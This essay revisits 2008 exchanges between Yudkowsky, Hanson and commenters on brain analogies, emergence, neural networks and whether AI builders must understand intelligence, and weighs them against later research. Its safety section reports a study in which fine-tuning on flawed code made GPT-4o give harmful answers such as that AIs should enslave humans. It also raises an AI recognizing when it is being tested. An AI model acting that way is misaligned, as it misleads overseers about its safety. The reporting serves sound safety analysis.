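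Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, developed this on 19 November using a hammer. A person needs to know a hammer's length, head mass and recoil to work out how hard it hits, but looks at its texture and colours to judge it as wall decoration. If a hammer and a mask have similar colours, that similarity matters for decoration but doesn't help estimate the effort of carrying them. Hanson concluded that what matters is whether a feature is relevant to the purpose, and that no feature is deep or superficial in itself.

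Yudkowsky replied the next day that none of these examples predicts anything about hammers by likening them to something else. He added that even choosing the relevant features depends on picturing causes. Hanson had written that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but anyone who imagines packing a thin, ten-foot pin will see that shape matters too. Yudkowsky also distinguished predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people from predicting it by knowing what the poison does where nerves meet muscles. Only the second method could work for something that had never happened before, such as the appearance of the first molecule that copied itself, which resembled nothing earlier in the universe.

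Hanson replied that everything is new to us at some point, and that people always make sense of new things with abstractions they learned from old ones. He also worried that Yudkowsky's readers would copy his method badly, because predicting from causes leaves so much room for bias.

Hanson was right that relevance depends on the purpose, and Yudkowsky was right that judging it takes some causal knowledge. Having units called neurons was a poor basis for comparing neural networks to brains. A better basis was that both adjust a huge number of connections in response to experience. Someone who compared them on that basis in 2008 would have had a reason to expect more from larger networks with more data, though no guarantee.

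Yudkowsky's own statements allow for reasons of this kind. In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), he has a character argue that comparisons weaken gradually as differences grow. If many people sleep eight hours, the next person probably will, but a cat may not. Yet in the post on surface analogies, he stressed that no law requires two things that share one property to share any other. A shared property can be evidence of others without such a law. One commenter argued that if two things share a property, the simplest guess is that they share the rest. He later accepted that this guess is better than each specific alternative but not better than all of them together.

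### What the brain did show

A commenter called derekz thought that analogies were excellent for generating guesses, but that guesses have to be checked some other way, because an analogy never makes anything true. Another said he would feel no shame in trying flapping wings on a flying machine, so long as he didn't assume they would work. Yudkowsky accepted most of this the same day, writing in *Failure By Affective Analogy* that flapping wings had been worth trying once, but that people should notice when the wings keep failing. The Wright brothers took a good guess from birds after Wilbur noticed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, and they built wings that a pilot could twist.

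Several commenters pointed out that the brain is our only proof that higher intelligence can exist. Its existence proves that ordinary matter can think, and that evolution found at least one way to arrange matter so that it does. Although this doesn't prove that a simplified copy of the brain will think, it does give a researcher a place to start.

Resemblance to the brain is a much stronger argument for exact copies. One commenter noted that scientists understood the retina and the auditory cortex well enough to simulate them, and he expected the same of a whole brain, with the technology ready in 15 to 20 years. Yudkowsky agreed that such a project would eventually succeed if its builders were willing to run flawed copies of human minds to fix them, which he considered unethical. But he doubted that anybody had ever reproduced a useful function by copying neurons accurately without understanding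 how the larger circuit worked.

Later work on flies partly answers Yudkowsky. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of a fruit fly's brain, built from a map of its connections and the same simple model for each of its roughly 125,000 neurons. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified neurons that make the fly start feeding, although nobody had programmed in how feeding works. Engineers got much further towards human-level abilities, however, with trained networks that copy no particular brain.

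Other readers objected that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, and asked which AI researchers believed that a vat of badly simulated neurons would become intelligent. One of them, Jeff, described Blue Brain, a project that modelled neurons in detail and checked at every stage that the simulation responded like real tissue. Yudkowsky replied by naming Artificial Development, a company that had raised millions of dollars, and said that such thinking had been popular in the 1980s. Jeff accepted this. Yudkowsky added that he had nothing but respect for people who knew that gradient descent isn't magic, and for those who modelled neurons in order to understand them.

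That exchange greatly narrows Yudkowsky's argument. The argument applies to promoters who offered resemblance to the brain instead of an explanation, but it is no reason to doubt researchers who were testing what networks could do. The posts don't make this distinction clearly, and readers later argued over whether he had dismissed neural networks altogether.

### Emergence

Commenters on *Selling Nonapples* also defended bottom-up AI by comparing it to markets and evolution. One observed that markets work without a central processor, and another that evolution had produced intelligence by combining simple local systems into more complex ones. Yudkowsky told the first that there are so many possible decentralized designs that some are bound to be good, and that the difficulty is finding them. He told the second not to copy evolution, which he called a "Blind Idiot God" with far more time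 than any engineer.

Yudkowsky had attacked the idea behind these comparisons in *The Futility of Emergence*, a post from August 2007. People say that intelligence "emerges" from neurons as if that explained it. He suggested deleting the word, leaving only the claim that intelligence comes from neurons, and checking whether we can predict any less. He also suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical", which leaves the reader knowing as much as before.

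Yudkowsky's critics answered that "emergence" does have a meaning, which is that a property depends on how the parts interact and no part has it alone. This rules out, for example, a single neuron that does the thinking. But it doesn't specify which interactions produce intelligence, so nobody in 2008 could have used it to decide which network to build.

The same problem came up with large language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities as emergent if small models lacked them and large ones had them. A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about 0.1% of the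 problems (0.5¹⁰). At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%, so steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden new ability in the results. This arithmetic explains the apparent jump, which is much the kind of explanation Yudkowsky had wanted, although it does not explain why the steps improve.

The commenter who defended evolution also correctly suspected that systems built from hand-chosen structure and probabilities would hit the same limit as expert systems, because they could only be as smart as what people put into them. Today's networks do get most of their abilities from training, but they learn by backpropagation, which works quite differently from evolution.

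### Convolutional networks

The convolutional network, the type that won the image-recognition contest in 2012, is a good test of Yudkowsky's argument because its design was based on the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex of cats respond to an edge at one place and angle, while others respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this pattern in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one by backpropagation to read handwritten postal codes.

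The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and connecting each of them to each of 784 hidden units takes 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A 5 by 5 filter that feeds the same number of units takes 25 weights, because it uses the same ones at every position, and twenty different filters take 500.

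Sharing weights saves a lot of training data, since a network that has learned to detect a stroke in one corner can detect it in the others. That explanation would satisfy Yudkowsky's demand, because somebody who had never heard of a brain could follow it. Weight sharing is also one of the least brain-like parts of the design, because neurons in different parts of the cortex have no known way to copy one another's connection strengths.

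Engineers kept the design because it performed well in tests. In the 2012 contest, the winning network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Engineers were equally willing to abandon the design. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which has no sliding filters. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but it matched or beat them after training on 300 million.

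So the brain supplied a very good guess, and researchers used measurements to decide how long to keep it. Yudkowsky went too far, though, when he wrote that apart from the surface, brains and artificial networks are "nothing at all alike". In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared many networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The better a network was at recognizing objects, the better its units predicted how the monkeys' neurons would respond, even though nobody had trained it to match them.

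## Whether a builder must understand intelligence, and what the posts predicted

Yudkowsky's third argument was that people who build an AI should know why it will work. He put it most bluntly at the end of *Failure By Affective Analogy*: "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't." He thought a builder should have a good idea of specifically how the design will produce good results, but he did not expect the builder to write out every state of the program in advance or to know what a search will find before running it.

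The slogan is hard to reconcile with advice Yudkowsky gives a few lines earlier. He tells readers to be well calibrated, which means saying 60% when their information is good enough to make them right six times out of ten. If a builder is rightly 60% confident in a design, it has a 60% chance of working, even though the builder doesn't know that it will. He probably meant that working designs are so rare that a hopeful guess has almost no chance of success.

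Even on that reading, a field can succeed when nearly every builder in it fails. If 300 teams each try a design with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Yudkowsky set a higher standard for safety, saying that builders should ask whether the evidence forces them to believe that the AI will be Friendly. A possible reason is that the same arithmetic applies to disasters. If 300 powerful systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is also about 95%.

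### Five ways to avoid the problem

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* opens with a man who had no technical background asking Yudkowsky whether he was using neural networks. Yudkowsky answered "emphatically not". The man thought networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody had any idea how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work. When the man said that intelligence was too difficult to understand, so people would have to build it without understanding it, Yudkowsky objected that they could not then predict any good outcome, and that "for all you knew, the AI would go out and slaughter orphans".

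He went on to list five proposals for building AI without insight into intelligence:

1. Work out how many operations the brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that can match it, and run the best available neural network algorithms.
2. Wait for the internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Give a computer a huge number of common-sense facts and let it reason about them.
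4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Use an enormous amount of computing power to evolve an AI by simulated natural selection.

Yudkowsky wrote that copying the brain and simulating evolution would both eventually work, although simulating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He didn't predict whether brain-scale computing with neural networks would succeed or fail, and he allowed that a belief in building AI without understanding it is "not necessarily false". He was mainly criticizing a habit of mind. For example, one acquaintance insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as somebody spent that much, which Yudkowsky compared to hitting the problem with a really big rock.

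Yudkowsky thought the connectionists, like the logicians they criticized, were trying to build intelligence without understanding it. In his view, the connectionists never asked how logical deductions were supposed to add up to intelligence because they couldn't have answered the same question about their own networks. He compared both schools to alchemists, who memorized things to do with acid without realizing that they lacked chemistry. The work became much easier once scientists understood atoms and molecules.

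The post therefore makes one claim about capability and another about safety, and either could be true without the other. The first is that people who lack insight have no right to expect their AI to work, and will find building it slow and difficult. The second is that people who succeed anyway can't foresee whether the result will be good.

### The replies in 2008

Hanson warned against overrating insight. He wrote that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that anyone who wants to master them has to master the details. He added that people who hope for powerful insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights arrive, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anybody will find them in reasonable time. That is true, but it doesn't resolve Hanson's doubt that enough insights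 will arrive.

Another commenter suspected that intelligence would require a lot of parameter tweaking that nobody understands. This is close to what happened, except that the training procedure does most of the tweaking.

Jed Harris thought Yudkowsky's criticisms were fair but out of date. He said serious researchers had already moved on to statistical learning, the study of how programs can draw reliable conclusions from data, and that "neural networks" had for a while been just a label for it. He added that projects to enter common-sense knowledge by hand had always been marginal. He asked Yudkowsky to look at current work at Stanford by Thrun, Andrew Ng and Chris Manning.

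Yudkowsky agreed that much of the field had advanced. He liked statistical learning because its researchers can often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. But he thought people who set out to build "true AI" still tended to believe in mysterious algorithms. He called this a selection effect, presumably because people who understood the difficulty were less likely to start such a project.

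A commenter, Jeff, objected that Yudkowsky made evolution sound too slow. A population that reproduces asexually can improve only through new mutations, most of which do harm. Sex combines the genes of two parents who have both already survived, which allows much larger genetic changes without much loss of fitness. Jeff said this speeds up the search in proportion to the square root of the genome's length, which would be a factor of about 1,000 for a million genes. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth, which already included the effect of sexual reproduction.

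### What networks could not learn

Two commenters on *Logical or Connectionist AI?* had doubts about the networks themselves. One, using the name Marvin Minsky, doubted that they could recognize connected figures without a huge number of layers. The commenter defended Minsky's book and drew on its methods, but the username doesn't prove that Minsky wrote the comment.

Minsky and Papert had proved a narrower result about perceptrons of bounded order, in which each intermediate unit takes input from only a limited number of points and the output unit adds up the results. Such a machine can't determine whether a figure is connected once the picture is large enough. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online course, contrasts this correct theorem with the false conclusion that neural networks are useless for vision.

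Recent work on transformers settles much of the question about depth. In 2024 Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky showed that a transformer can determine which parts of a graph are connected with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal obtained a similar result in 2025, and also showed that no fixed number of layers is enough if a widely believed conjecture about computation holds. So the commenter was right that the depth has to grow, but it grows slowly. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points needs only about 20 rounds of doubling the path length, with a few layers per round, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The logarithmic results prove that suitable weights exist, but training doesn't always find them.

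The other commenter wrote that a network can learn a particular function but not how to learn. If the function changes, they argued, the network takes just as long to learn the new one, whereas a logical AI could detect how the function was changing and adapt. They suggested having an expert system guide the network's learning.

Researchers had already shown otherwise in 2001, when Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a network with loops on examples of many different functions, one function at a time. Afterwards the network could learn a new function of the same kind from a few examples without changing its weights. It had learned a learning procedure, which it carried out through changes in its internal activity.

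Large language models do this with text. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-3 to add three-digit numbers. It got about 34% right with no examples and about 80% when the prompt included worked examples, although its weights hadn't changed. The commenter was right about one limitation. What a model picks up this way is lost when the text is gone, and changing the weights still takes a lot of data.

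### Capability without understanding

Today's AI systems are strong evidence against Yudkowsky's capability claim. Their builders combined elements of his list: a great deal of computing power, neural networks, and a huge quantity of human knowledge, much of it from the internet. Instead of typing in facts, they had the network learn from the text. Claude, the AI system with which Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, was built this way, and nobody can explain step by step how such a network works.

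A reader in 2023 compared these builders to the Montgolfier brothers, who flew a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that the smoke lifted it. Yudkowsky had written that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly. But the Montgolfiers had seen many other things rise and float, and they could build a balloon, watch what happened and try again. AI researchers could likewise measure whether a change to a network helped before anyone knew why.

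They were not entirely without understanding, though. It varies a great deal with the question:

| Question about a large neural network | How well its builders can answer |
|---|---|
| How does training reduce its errors? | Exactly |
| How much will its average error fall with more computing power? | Quite well, from measured trends |
| Which new abilities will come with that? | Roughly |
| How does it carry out a given task? | In fragments |
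| What will it do in situations unlike its training? | Poorly |

Neel Nanda and colleagues found one such fragment in 2023. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then worked out how it did so. The network turned each number into an angle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and combined the angles using the identity cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it. This is the kind of explanation Yudkowsky wanted, but they found it after the network already worked, and it covers one simple task. Nanda said later that year that researchers do not know what deep neural networks do.

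Some of the capability claim still holds. Yudkowsky said that work without insight is slow and difficult, and current models do learn far less efficiently than people. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, so the models needed about 100,000 times as much language. A better theory might have made much of that training unnecessary, but companies turned out to be willing to train on that scale.

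### Safety without understanding

Yudkowsky's statement that a builder without understanding could not predict "any kind of positive outcome" is too strong. Companies test their models before release and can predict their everyday behaviour fairly well. If a model passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. A model that failed 0.1% of the time would have only a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing them all.

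That conclusion has two limits. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests could still fail up to a million times. The calculation also applies only to situations like those in the tests. The AI that Yudkowsky worried about would face new situations and might recognize when people were testing it.

Training can also affect behaviour in ways its designers do not foresee. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Experts the researchers had asked beforehand did not expect this.

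Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), trained older Claude models to give people advice about ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. When the researchers instead trained models on cases resembling the test, their test scores rose, but they did no better in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test could have mistaken this narrow improvement for a general one. But Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

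So developers can improve a model's behaviour, and sometimes the improvement generalizes widely. But they have to find out by experiment when it will, and they are nowhere near meeting Yudkowsky's standard, which is evidence that forces them to believe the system is safe. His safety claim has held up much better than his capability claim. Understanding might not be enough, though, since programmers who understand every line of ordinary software still ship it with bugs.

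### The dispute over what he predicted

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Quintin Pope published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's forecasts of doom. In the comments, one critic argued that Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks in 2008 and called their success "possibly the most important prediction to get right, to date". The critic also thought Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake about safety by assuming that a network can't acquire humanlike values unless it closely resembles a brain.

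A defender replied that Yudkowsky was dismissing people impressed by the networks' resemblance to brains, and had not claimed that networks wouldn't work. On this reading, he thought "if they did work, that would be bad news", because he hoped to make AI safe through a clean theory of intelligence. The defender pointed to the conversation about neural networks, where the man said that networks solve problems in ways nobody understands and Yudkowsky did not deny that they solve problems.

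His other writing from 2008 supports both sides. In the comments on *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he wrote "I'm no fan of neurons" and added that other posts might make this clearer. But in a book chapter from that year, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he listed neural networks among the techniques that had grown more powerful over decades. He called them opaque and described a "nightmare scenario" in which the world had powerful, mature AI techniques that nobody could use to build Friendly AI. He would have had little reason to worry about this if he had been certain that neural networks would never become powerful.

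Another critic wrote that Yudkowsky had communicated very badly if he did not mean that larger networks would fail without a theory of intelligence. That seems fair, although he never stated such a forecast, and someone can reject a bad argument for networks and still expect them to succeed. He promised eventual success for two of his five methods but not for neural networks, and he mocked people who were excited about neural networks. A reader who trusted him in 2008 would have wrongly expected little from them.

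Some defenders suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about the potential of networks because he considered them dangerous. The critic answered that he could have published a hash of his prediction, a string of characters that would reveal nothing at the time but could later prove what he had written. If publishing a hash would count in his favour, not publishing one must count slightly against him. For example, if there was a 30% chance that he foresaw the success of networks, and a 20% chance that he would then have published a hash, finding none lowers the 30% to 0.24/0.94, or about 26%. The defender who had raised the possibility of deliberate silence doubted that this kind of calculation suits real people, but agreed that the posts were evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment of which research would work.

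Critics also dispute Yudkowsky's account of other people's forecasts. Moravec did predict in *Mind Children* that a supercomputer would match the brain's computing power by about 2010, but a section heading in the book puts human equivalence 40 years away, which would be 2028. One reader found no evidence that Moravec expected human-level AI as soon as a supercomputer was powerful enough. If he didn't, Yudkowsky presented a forecast that now looks quite good as a failed one.

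### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

Bouchard's *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (2023) compared the 2008 posts with Yudkowsky's 2023 TED talk, in which Yudkowsky guessed that AI smarter than humanity was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away. Bouchard could not find an explanation for Yudkowsky's change of mind and asked LessWrong readers for help.

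Yudkowsky wrote neither of the two direct answers. One reader asked whether the 2008 passage was really about how people advertised neural networks. Another had heard that Yudkowsky was surprised when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and guessed that this was the turning point. In the longest reply, a third reader said that Yudkowsky had never denied that networks could work and had got only the timing wrong, as almost everybody had. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic laboratories had achieved little with networks beyond reading handwritten digits.

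In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky recalled having told people that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to general intelligence, and said that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected. Transformers date from 2017, so his remarks don't settle what he believed in 2008. But they show that he underestimated neural networks long after they had started to succeed, and that he admitted it.

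The dispute resumed in late 2025, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held its first fundraiser in six years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard wrote that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had considered symbolic AI, the logical approach, more likely than neural networks to produce general intelligence. Another commenter said this was made up, and quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that logical AI would not produce it even on a computer the size of the moon. Bouchard at first stood by the claim, citing a Facebook discussion. On 18 January 2026, after finding the old comments, Bouchard added a correction to the posts, saying that important details were wrong and that readers should treat the recollections as unreliable. The correction removes the main evidence that Yudkowsky ever preferred symbolic AI, though it does not affect the evidence that he expected too little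 of neural networks.

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied that the choice between symbolic AI and neural networks "was never a crux" for Yudkowsky. Sabien said that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about methods had turned out wrong, but that what mattered was how powerful a system is and how precisely anyone can specify its goals. He compared this to a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, where everybody knows Stockfish will win even though nobody can predict its moves. He added that neural networks had only made things worse, because people now grow systems that they don't understand.

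Bouchard answered that the danger depends on how the technology works. A network trained on human writing might be enough like a person to be safe, or different in a harmless way. The chess comparison can't settle this because it assumes an opponent that wants to win, and Bouchard and Sabien disagree about whether a trained network will have goals that conflict with ours.
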